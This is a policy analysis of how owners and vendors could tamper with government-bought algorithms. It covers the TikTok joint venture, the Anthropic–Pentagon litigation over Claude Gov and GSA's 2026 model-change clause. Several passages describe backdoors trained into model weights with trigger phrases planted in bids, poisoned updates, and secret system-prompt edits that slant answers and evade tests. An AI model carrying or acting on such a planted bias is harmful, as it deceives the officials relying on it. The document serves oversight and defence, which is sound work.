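The government had evidence of manipulation only from other countries. It said that ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's request, but the Department of Justice conceded in its *Brief for the Respondent* (2024) that the record did not show ByteDance doing so on TikTok in the United States. An intelligence official cited a Network Contagion Research Institute study that found relatively few TikTok posts on subjects sensitive to China compared with Instagram. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor hired by TikTok, replied that the study counted posts rather than views and did not account for Instagram's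 seven-year head start or TikTok's younger users. His criticisms are sound, though limited, and they show how hard it is to prove or disprove bias from outside.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on both grounds on December 6, 2024. It noted that TikTok had "never squarely denie[d]" manipulating content at China's direction. The court deferred to the government's national security judgement on whether Oracle's review would fail, rather than making its own finding. The judges also said that the kill switch TikTok had offered as a concession would raise free-speech questions of its own, because it would give officials a continuing role in running a major communications platform.

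In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law on the data ground. The justices concluded that Congress would have passed it for that reason alone, so they did not rule on whether the concern about manipulation also justified it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed the omission, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court has therefore not decided whether the government may force a sale to prevent a biased algorithm, or whether inspection could have made a sale unnecessary.

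### The joint venture of 2026

Trump put off enforcing the law while his administration arranged a deal. In January 2026 ByteDance and a group of investors set up the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which took over the staff and systems of the existing USDS. Fortune (2026) observed that the result looked a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, and that it would still bring ByteDance meaningful revenue.

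The main change is in ownership. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which the 2024 law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

| Feature | Draft agreement, August 2022 | Joint venture, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance's share of the US company | 100% | 19.9% |
| Board | Three directors with no ties to ByteDance, approved by the government | Seven directors, most of them American, including TikTok's chief executive |
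| Who trains the recommendation models | USDS, in Oracle's cloud | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Who inspects the code | Oracle, as a contractor | The joint venture, with help from Oracle, a part-owner |
| Government's power to stop the service | Temporary stop for listed breaches | None announced |

The new arrangement is in some respects looser than the draft the government rejected. Hypebeast's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture Puts U.S. User Data in Oracle Cloud* reports that Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, has a seat on the new board. The draft would have kept him off it. But ByteDance can no longer outvote the other owners, so the directors have much less reason to fear the company.

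The joint venture says in its announcement, published by Silver Lake, that it will "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US users' data, review source code continuously, and have the final say on content moderation. The original algorithm still comes from ByteDance. White House officials said in September 2025 that Oracle would license a copy (Fortune, *Larry Ellison’s Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm*, 2025). China had forbidden the algorithm's export, so a licence presumably needed Beijing's consent as well as ByteDance's.

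The licence terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the joint venture can rewrite the algorithm or only retrain it, or what happens if ByteDance stops supplying improvements. The joint venture promises Americans a "global TikTok experience", which suggests that ByteDance's engineers still send it code regularly. If so, Oracle faces much the same review that it once expected to take three years. It is also unclear whether retraining means starting from scratch or adjusting models that ByteDance had already trained. Adjusted models could still rank some content as they did before.

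There is little public evidence of how any of this has worked since January. Nobody has published an audit of the retrained algorithm or a count of the updates Oracle has held back.

### New owners could tamper too

The sale reduced one owner's influence and gave influence to several others. The 2024 law was aimed only at control by a foreign adversary, so it does not stop an American owner from manually boosting videos that favour a politician or another of the owner's companies. The D.C. Circuit explained that new owners could show the same mix of content as before.

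Users raised this worry before the sale. Talia Cadet, a book reviewer with 129,000 followers and one of the people who sued, told the court that she had seen Twitter's algorithm and user experience change after it became X, and that she expected the same from a sale of TikTok. Her declaration, in the Supreme Court appendix, is one user's impression, but it is hard to dispute that a new owner can change a platform's algorithm.

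Under the 2022 draft, Oracle would have inspected another company's code for a fee. It now owns part of the service it inspects, and an order to bias the feed could come from its own management. A separate inspector with no shares in the joint venture, like the one in the 2022 draft, would be a better check.

The government has limited power to prevent this on a public platform, because an American company's choices about what to show are a form of speech. A ministry buying a language model has more power, because it can specify in the contract what the model should do and refuse any version that does something else, without restricting what the vendor tells the public.

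### What carries over to a language model

Source-code inspection would be less useful for a language model than for TikTok. A language model's code mostly combines the user's words with the model's weights, and the same code can run an intact model or a tampered one. The tampering would be in the weights, which are billions of numbers that no inspector can read for meaning. TikTok's ranking models pose the same problem, which is partly why the draft agreement controlled their training as well as their code.

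Inspectors could still learn something from the software around the model, such as its filters and routing. A reviewer who compared each new version with the previous one might well have noticed the old instructions that returned to Grok in July 2025.

Separate retraining could do more, but it would be expensive. A recommendation engine learns largely from what its users watch, and the joint venture has that data. Pre-training a language model, by contrast, takes computing power and specialists that few organisations have, and a government that did it would in effect become an AI developer. More realistically, a government could take the vendor's pre-trained model and do the post-training itself, with its own examples and staff. That would prevent the owner from tampering with post-training, but it would not reliably remove a backdoor planted in the pre-training data, and the government's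 version might well perform worse than the vendor's.

The controlled release path is the most promising part of the TikTok plan. An independent host would receive each new version from the vendor, test it and put it into service only after the government agreed. The vendor's employees could not change the running copy. This should be easier in one respect for a language model than it was for TikTok, because a system prompt is short enough for an official to read in full. New weights would arrive less often than new prompts but take far longer to test, and the tests could miss a well-hidden preference.

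The vendor would have to trust the host with its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, and the government would get improvements late. The host would also need a faster route for urgent security fixes, which could not wait for a full review, but an owner might try to pass off another change as urgent. The host could limit that risk by excluding new weights and prompts from the fast route and accepting only changes to the surrounding software.

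The government should also have a milder remedy than TikTok's kill switch. If the host kept the last approved version ready to run, officials could go back to it the same day if they suspected a breach, without having to prove one first.

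## Claude on classified networks: can a vendor alter an isolated model?

Under the TikTok plan, Oracle would have run the service while ByteDance's engineers kept sending it new code. Some US government networks give vendors less access than that. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and some of their copies run on classified networks that Anthropic cannot reach. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026, and the resulting lawsuits put on record what a vendor can still do to such a copy.

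The Pentagon's complaint was about the company as a whole, not an order from its founders. But a controlling owner acts through the company's staff and their access, so the founders could not do anything that Anthropic itself cannot.

### How a version of Claude enters service

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trains for national security customers, since March 2025. It gets them through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the process, mostly from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector:

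1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Its part in the installation ends there.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with people's responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work, though it responds to feedback and requests.
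3. The Pentagon approves the model for operational use.
4. If Anthropic wants to change the model, it has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests. The Pentagon decides when to install it.

The weights of a running copy do not change with use. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect a use the company considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene.

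Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the deployed model as having "no back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable the model. Some Anthropic engineers hold security clearances and may work on a deployed model, but only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them. An owner could in principle give such an engineer an order, but the engineer would have to carry it out on the customer's premises or systems while the customer watched.

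Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down its own power. The Pentagon controls the systems, though, and could have contradicted the account. In the California case, the Pentagon offered no evidence against it, and its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. But in the Washington case, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, filed a declaration listing ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery. Those listed for after delivery apparently included the cleared engineers.

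The arrangement also shifts considerable trust to the cloud operator and the contractor. They run the platform and the software around the model, so their executives could order a change or an interruption. The cloud company's tests also may not be fully independent. The cloud providers Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least 10% of Anthropic when the company filed its brief. If one of them hosts the model, it has a financial interest in the product it is testing, much as Oracle now does with TikTok. The Pentagon's own tests are a better safeguard.

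### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the court papers call the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about Americans.

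Amodei published the statement on February 26, 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. The Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws on March 3, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

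Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that he doubted the company would leave its software running, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record connect the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

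The government then changed its argument. In a sworn declaration on March 17, Michael still called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned update.

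This retreat is good evidence that isolation works against remote interference. The Pentagon had access to the systems and a strong motive to find a remote switch, yet it stopped claiming one existed. The fear of a poisoned update is technically much sounder, because Anthropic could poison an update without any connection to the network.

Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He said the company's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denies asking for any role in approving operations and offered contract wording that ruled out such a role. Even if Michael is right, Anthropic could not have enforced the veto through an isolated copy of Claude. The model cannot check whether anyone has made the call, so it would carry out the task or refuse it according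 to its training.

### The August ruling in San Francisco

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces lets the Pentagon act on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at hidden acts such as malicious code, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first.

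Lin noted that many defence suppliers could try to secretly add unwanted functions in an update, so she saw nothing in Claude's technology that made Anthropic riskier than its competitors. She also saw no emergency, because the Pentagon controlled when any future model went into service. The Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

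Lin found that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the Pentagon's tests were adequate. That was enough to decide the lawsuit, but it did not establish that the tests would catch a poisoned model. A buyer would want to know how often the tests find deliberately planted flaws.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

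### The September ruling in Washington

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the 2-1 majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (September 25, 2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use.

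Much of the case depended on those verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. Under these definitions, a supplier can do either without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

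The majority's reasoning about updates is the most useful part of the opinion for other buyers. Anthropic had stressed that it could not alter a deployed model. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. A customer that has to keep up with the technology must accept new models from the vendor, and each delivery gives the vendor another chance to change how Claude behaves. Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May, when he suggested forgetting about a real-time kill switch because the Pentagon would still be worried about an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

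The majority also relied on refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution. According to the D.C. Circuit, such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such incident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

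Anthropic cannot enforce its contractual usage policy on an isolated network because it cannot see what users are doing. Claude's trained refusals still apply there because they are in the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore truthfully deny having a remote veto, while the majority could still point to restrictions that limited what users in the field could do.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the court's majority concluded the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks that the department considered authorized. The majority also let the Pentagon cut all ties with Anthropic instead of reviewing each contractor's use of Claude.

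Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same verbs, several of which imply malice, as requiring deliberate subversion through deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to count as a manipulator. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA says her dissent deals only with this definition, so the majority's point about new versions could be right even if its reading of the law is wrong.

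Both rulings can stand. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

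### Whether openness matters to a buyer

Anthropic published its two limits and publicly refused to drop them. The Pentagon had known about them for more than a year and had used Claude under them, so they were not owner tampering. Anthropic argued in its brief that a saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms and then subverted the software. This is a convincing defence of Anthropic, but it should worry buyers, because a vendor's willingness to sign whatever the Pentagon proposes is no evidence of what is in its model's weights.

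The government's supporters think the distinction matters much less. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the first stage of the Washington case. It argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This argument has some merit. If a model refuses a task during an operation, it doesn't help the officer using it that the vendor announced the restriction a year earlier.

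For planning, a buyer should treat announced and hidden limits as similar risks to availability, but they call for different remedies. Officials can read a published limit, test for it before they buy and use another model for the tasks it excludes, none of which they can do with a hidden limit. Blacklisting a company for stating its limits also gives other vendors a reason to hide theirs, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about the models it buys.

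The Pentagon's remedy also did not match the danger it described. The government told the California court that it would have taken none of these steps if Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" term. But accepting it would not have changed what Anthropic could train into the next version of Claude. If the concern was poisoned updates, the Pentagon needed stronger tests of every vendor's models and perhaps access to their training records.

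The majority treated motive as irrelevant, and a similar argument supports a contract that covers all unapproved changes, whether or not anyone can prove bad intent. But such a contract would apply to changes made after the government had accepted a version, while the majority applied its test to restrictions that the Pentagon had accepted in earlier agreements and later wanted to remove.

### Other vendors on classified networks

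OpenAI agreed to supply the US military after the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to Newsday. OpenAI's arrangement may give it a larger ongoing role. Lin's order refers to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer.

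How much such a layer matters to a buyer depends on who can change it. If it is a filter that the Pentagon tests, installs and then controls, it is part of the approved version. If OpenAI's own cleared employees run and update it, they could correct a dangerous flaw within hours, without waiting for a new model. They could also block a request or remove a passage from an answer on an executive's order. The Pentagon would then have given a vendor it trusted more practical control over operations than the excluded vendor had.

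Less is known about who runs Grok on classified systems. The public record on the version used in the Iran strikes does not establish whether xAI's staff could change it or whether it relied on xAI's servers. To judge the risk, a buyer needs to know who can edit each component and who has to approve the edit, not just who the vendor is and whether the system is classified.

| Component or role | Claude Gov, as Anthropic describes it | OpenAI, if its staff run the safety layer | Grok in the Iran strikes |
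| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to the running model | None by the vendor | Vendor could change the layer, though not necessarily the weights | Not public |
| Ability to block a request | Only through refusals trained in before delivery | Yes, in real time | Not public |
| Vendor staff on the system | Only with the Pentagon's permission and oversight | Yes | Not public |

### What an owner could still do

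Suppose the founder with the broadband business supplies the Pentagon with an isolated model. Without help from someone inside, the founder can no longer change the prompt, reroute requests, switch the service off or find out what officials are asking.

The founder can still have a backdoor trained into the weights before delivery, with a trigger phrase that appears only in real work. The founder would not need network access to deliver that phrase, because classified networks take in outside material such as news articles, foreign documents and suppliers' bids. The broadband company could put an unusual phrase in its own bid, and the model would rate the bid more highly when an official uploaded it. Neither side in the litigation produced evidence of such a backdoor in Claude.

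The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that performed badly or refused ordinary military tasks. They are less likely to catch a narrow preference about one company, because testers would have to ask about that company in roughly the right words. Researchers have tested ways to find planted objectives, but Lin's order describes the Pentagon's method only as realistic prompts and comparisons.

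Isolation does make the tests more reliable in other ways. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so its staff could not recognise a test and temporarily restore honest answers, as they could with a hosted model. Testers can ask the same question a thousand times, knowing that nobody has changed the weights between attempts. They can also run the old and new versions side by side. If both versions favour the same bidder, comparing them with another vendor's model might reveal the bias.

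An owner cannot quietly remove a backdoor from the Pentagon's copy of the weights, and investigators could examine that copy years later with better tools. The risk of later discovery should deter an owner who expects to be in business for a long time. The owner must also plan the tampering months ahead and cannot easily find out whether it worked.

An owner can also withhold the next version, refuse technical help or decline to renew the licence. The installed copies would keep running, which gives the customer time that a ministry using a hosted service would not have. But the customer would get no new models from that vendor, and it might need a court's help to keep using the old one if the licence required it to stop.

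The Anthropic dispute gives some idea of how long a large customer needs to replace a vendor's model. Hegseth called the company's conduct a betrayal but required it to keep providing services for up to six months, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the changeover. Amodei had already offered to keep the models available for as long as the transition required. An owner who wanted leverage might not have offered this, so a contract should guarantee a transition period from the start.

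### Delayed fixes and older models

Isolation delays every improvement. Because Anthropic replaces Claude's weights as a whole, it cannot send a small patch to fix one unwanted behavior. It has to train another model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon have to test before anyone can use it. If a vendor released a model every three months and approval took another three, officials would always be using a model between three and six months old, while commercial customers had the newest one. At the May hearing, one speaker predicted that AI would be totally different within three months.

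The Pentagon or its contractor could address some problems more quickly by changing the system prompt, adding a filter or no longer using the model for a particular task. Fixing ordinary security holes in the surrounding software does not require new weights either. But a weakness in the model itself, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document, could remain until the replacement arrives. Longer testing gives the customer a better chance of finding a poisoned update, but it also leaves users exposed to known flaws for longer.

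The majority's remark about amber is therefore right over a year or two but overstated for any single update. A ministry that distrusts a new version can usually wait a few months, especially if it can use a second vendor's model for urgent work. It cannot wait indefinitely without falling behind its adversaries, who may be using current models. The value of a right to refuse an update therefore depends on how long the customer can keep using the old version.

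These drawbacks are easier to justify for targeting or intelligence analysis than for drafting letters. Isolation also requires secure servers and people who can test and run the model, which many civilian agencies lack. Most of those agencies will probably keep using hosted models that the vendor can change at any time. The government has to rely more on its contracts for those models, and the GSA drafted a clause on such changes during the Anthropic dispute.

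## The US draft contract clause on changes to language models

The GSA's standard contract clause requires vendors to report some of the changes they make to language models the government uses. The agency published drafts of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in March and June 2026.

The clause has since taken effect. Comments on the June draft closed on August 3, and GSA issued the final text as a class deviation on September 28. A class deviation departs from GSA's own purchasing regulation and serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. According to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, could use the clause immediately and may choose whether to add it to existing contracts. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. GSA still plans a formal rule, with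 another round of public comment, but has set no date.

### Notice periods in the June draft

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the June draft's detailed rules on changes to models. The duties fell first on the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government. This may be the model's developer, or a reseller or software firm that builds on someone else's model.

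The draft clause required the contractor to give written notice at least 30 days before any planned material change to the service. These changes included replacing or materially changing a model, changing the company that develops or operates it, and modifying a model to comply with a foreign government's rules. For an emergency or unplanned change, the contractor had to give notice immediately and then describe how it could repair or reverse the change.

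The contractor had a separate deadline of seven days to report any change that materially increased bias, weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful. It had to explain the change's purpose, how it had evaluated the effects and what new limitations it had found. The seven days began when the contractor identified the harm, not when it made the change, so a contractor that never tested for bias might never have to report an increase in it.

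Before retiring a model, the contractor also had to give 30 days' notice and let the agency use the old and new versions at the same time. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had specified 30 days of overlap for major versions and 15 for minor ones, though it required only "reasonable effort" to provide them. The overlap is probably the most useful protection in either draft, because officials can ask both versions the same questions and look for unexplained differences. But it applies only when one model replaces another, so it would not keep an old version running after an edit to the system prompt.

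Contractors objected that they could not report changes they did not know about. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained that a contractor using another company's model often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes, and has no leverage to demand earlier warning. The Coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, wanted to limit the duty to changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. That limit would be fair to resellers, but nobody would have to report a change the developer kept secret. The Coalition's better suggestion was that GSA negotiate terms directly with the main model developers and publish a list of those it had accepted.

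The law firm PilieroMazza warned that even routine model updates would require notice. The concern is reasonable because an official who receives hundreds of notices a year will probably stop reading them. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked for a risk-based definition of material change. But any such threshold lets the company making the change judge first whether it is material, and a single sentence in a system prompt can determine which bidder wins even if it looks trivial.

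### Political slant and secret tests

The June draft required models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Contractors could not intentionally embed partisan or ideological judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts, other configuration, or the documents a model retrieves before answering. These are most of the methods an owner could use to slant answers. But the ban applied only to politics and ideology, so an owner who made a model favour his own broadband company would not have broken it. GSA would also have had to show that the contractor acted intentionally.

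The government could run automated tests for slant at any time without disclosing them. The March text specified that the government could test the working system as configured for its users, and required the contractor to provide the tools. It also classified the tests as Government Data, which contractors may not use to train their models. A vendor that tuned a model to pass the tests would therefore breach the contract, though the agency might have trouble detecting this.

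The software trade group BSA objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" and wanted GSA to use widely available evaluation methods. Secret tests can be unfair, since a contractor could lose a contract over a test it has never seen. However, an owner planning to tamper with a model could check the altered version against a public test and adjust it until it passed. GSA could keep the questions secret and still publish what they measure and what score counts as a failure.

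### From the drafts to the October clause

In October, GSA dropped most of the language on partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). She considered the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

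Civil society groups had worried more about officials than about owners, because officials might use a neutrality rule to impose their own politics. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the new text makes this harder but that an official could still "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The government also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation found unclear.

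| Subject | March draft | June draft | October clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | AI systems in general | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language models the government buys, including productivity tools |
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying one | Same | Notice within seven days, for material changes |
| Slanted answers | Commercial efforts to avoid partisan judgments | Explicit ban, naming system prompts and training | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
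| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by each contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

Will's report on the October text describes the seven-day notice but not the 30-day or emergency notices, so an agency that wants those should check that its contract includes them.

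The October clause may also not cover some model developers. The June draft had four supplementary clauses that would have extended its duties to developers, operators and other suppliers. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted this approach. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a company now counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data.

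This makes sense for protecting data, but not for preventing tampering. A developer that hands a finished model to a cloud company and never sees a government request appears to fall outside the definition. But because the developer trains the weights, its owner could plant a bias that the cloud company could not detect.

### What the OMB memoranda require vendors to disclose

GSA wrote the clause partly to carry out White House policy. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to federal agencies, has published three relevant memoranda.

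Two Office of Management and Budget memos date from April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires the agencies, not vendors, to assess the impact of high-risk uses. The June draft would have made contractors supply the information needed for an assessment. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, and is mostly about protecting government data and avoiding dependence on one vendor. It also advises agencies to consider making contractors disclose whether they will use AI in their work.

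M-26-04, from December 2025, applies the unbiased AI principles and requires the most information from vendors. At a minimum, an agency must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The agency can also ask for more detail about training and bias tests. The executive order lets vendors show neutrality by disclosing the system prompt and discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

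These documents describe a model at the time of purchase. None of the three memoranda gives an agency a running record of prompt edits, so a vendor could disclose an unbiased system prompt in January and add a biased sentence to it in February.

Under one broader requirement in both GSA drafts, contractors had to provide, on request, documentation of known biases, including those arising from "commercial, political, or personal considerations". This would cover an owner's private interests, but contractors had to hand over only existing commercial documentation. An owner who ordered a secret change would be very unlikely to have it recorded there.

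### An order on a Friday night

Suppose the founder with the broadband business controls a vendor that sells a hosted model directly to a federal agency. At 10 p.m. on a Friday, the founder phones an engineer and has him add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat complaints about the broadband company as unreliable. On Monday morning, an official uses the model to compare bids. The contract contains the October clause. Assume, in the agency's favor, that it also contains the June notice periods.

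If the edit is material, the vendor breaches the 30-day rule as soon as the sentence takes effect. The vendor might argue that one sentence does not materially change the service, but that would be hard to defend if the sentence affected which bid looked best. If the founder calls the edit an emergency fix, the vendor must give notice that night.

The founder has also probably breached the October duty to configure the model for accuracy and objectivity, since an instruction to disbelieve genuine complaints is not a reasonable effort at either. The October clause requires the vendor to report a material violation within 72 hours, so the report is due by 10 p.m. on Monday, about half a day after the official compared the bids. The seven-day notice of increased bias is not due until the following Friday.

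Only the founder and the engineer are certain to know about the edit. The company must report it, but everyone who could send the report works for the founder. The False Claims Act, an older law against defrauding the government, might give the engineer a stronger reason to report the edit. If the vendor bills the agency while hiding a serious breach, an employee can sue on the government's behalf and typically receives 15 to 30% of any money recovered.

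The agency would have little evidence of its own. It could keep the official's question and the model's answer, put the same question to another vendor's model, and notice that only one model dismissed the complaints. Its secret tests would detect the change only if they included questions about that company. The March draft also required the system to show which sources it had used and why it had routed a request to a particular model. Those records could reveal a rigged search or a swapped model, but not a sentence added to the prompt.

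The prompt's edit history would be the best evidence, but it would be on the vendor's servers, and the vendor might refuse an agency's request for it on the ground that its prompts are trade secrets. The June draft required audit logs, but these had to track processing without capturing government data, so they might record that the model answered a question on Monday but not what it answered. If the founder had the sentence removed from the prompt on Monday evening, asking the question again on Tuesday would produce a normal answer.

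The June draft gives the agency one more argument if its own staff wrote the system prompt. Prompts submitted by or for the government count as Government Data, which the government owns, so the founder would have tampered with the agency's property by adding the sentence to the prompt. The founder could avoid this argument by putting the sentence in a separate set of instructions belonging to the vendor.

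The agency's strongest remedy under the October clause is to suspend its use of the model, which it can do at any time without first proving why the answers changed. It could then repeat the comparison by hand or with another model before awarding the contract. This would be much harder for an agency with only one vendor.

The financial penalty is weak. Under the June draft, the vendor owed removal costs only if it failed to fix the problem after written notice and the government then terminated the contract. The founder could delete the sentence after receiving notice and owe nothing under that provision. The October cap would limit the vendor's liability for those costs to $500,000 on a $2 million order. If the clause applied to an order at the 42 cents GSA negotiated for Grok, the cap would be about 10 cents. The agency could still seek ordinary damages for breach of contract, but it would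 have to prove its loss and show that the breach caused it.

### Analysis: the gaps and wording that could close them

In June, GSA asked the public whether the draft dealt adequately with changes that "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" without any change in the contracting company. This came close to addressing owner tampering, but the question covered only foreign ownership or control. The June criteria favoured models from companies incorporated in the United States, subject to US law and free from foreign adversaries' control. A company could meet all of these criteria even if a US founder held 80% of its votes.

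The wording in this table is analysis and does not come from GSA or any commenter.

| Gap | Possible wording |
| --- | --- |
| The ownership criteria concern foreign control | "The Contractor must name every person who can direct its management, of any nationality, and list that person's other businesses that sell to the Government." |
| No explicit ban on favouring the owner's businesses | "The Contractor must not train or configure the LLM to favour the Contractor, its owners or their other interests." |
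| The contractor need not disclose weights, source code or trade secrets | "The Contractor must disclose all prompts, filters and routing rules applied to Government requests, and a checksum of the weights. It may not withhold these as trade secrets." |
| The company the owner controls reports on itself | "The Contractor's systems must send a record of every change to a log held by the Government, before the change takes effect. Employees may report violations directly to the contracting officer." |
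| The agency receives notice but has no right to refuse | "No change takes effect for Government users until the contracting officer accepts it. Urgent security fixes are exempt if they leave weights and prompts unchanged." |
| Developers that never handle government data may owe no notices | "These duties apply to the LLM's developer, whether or not it handles Government Data." |
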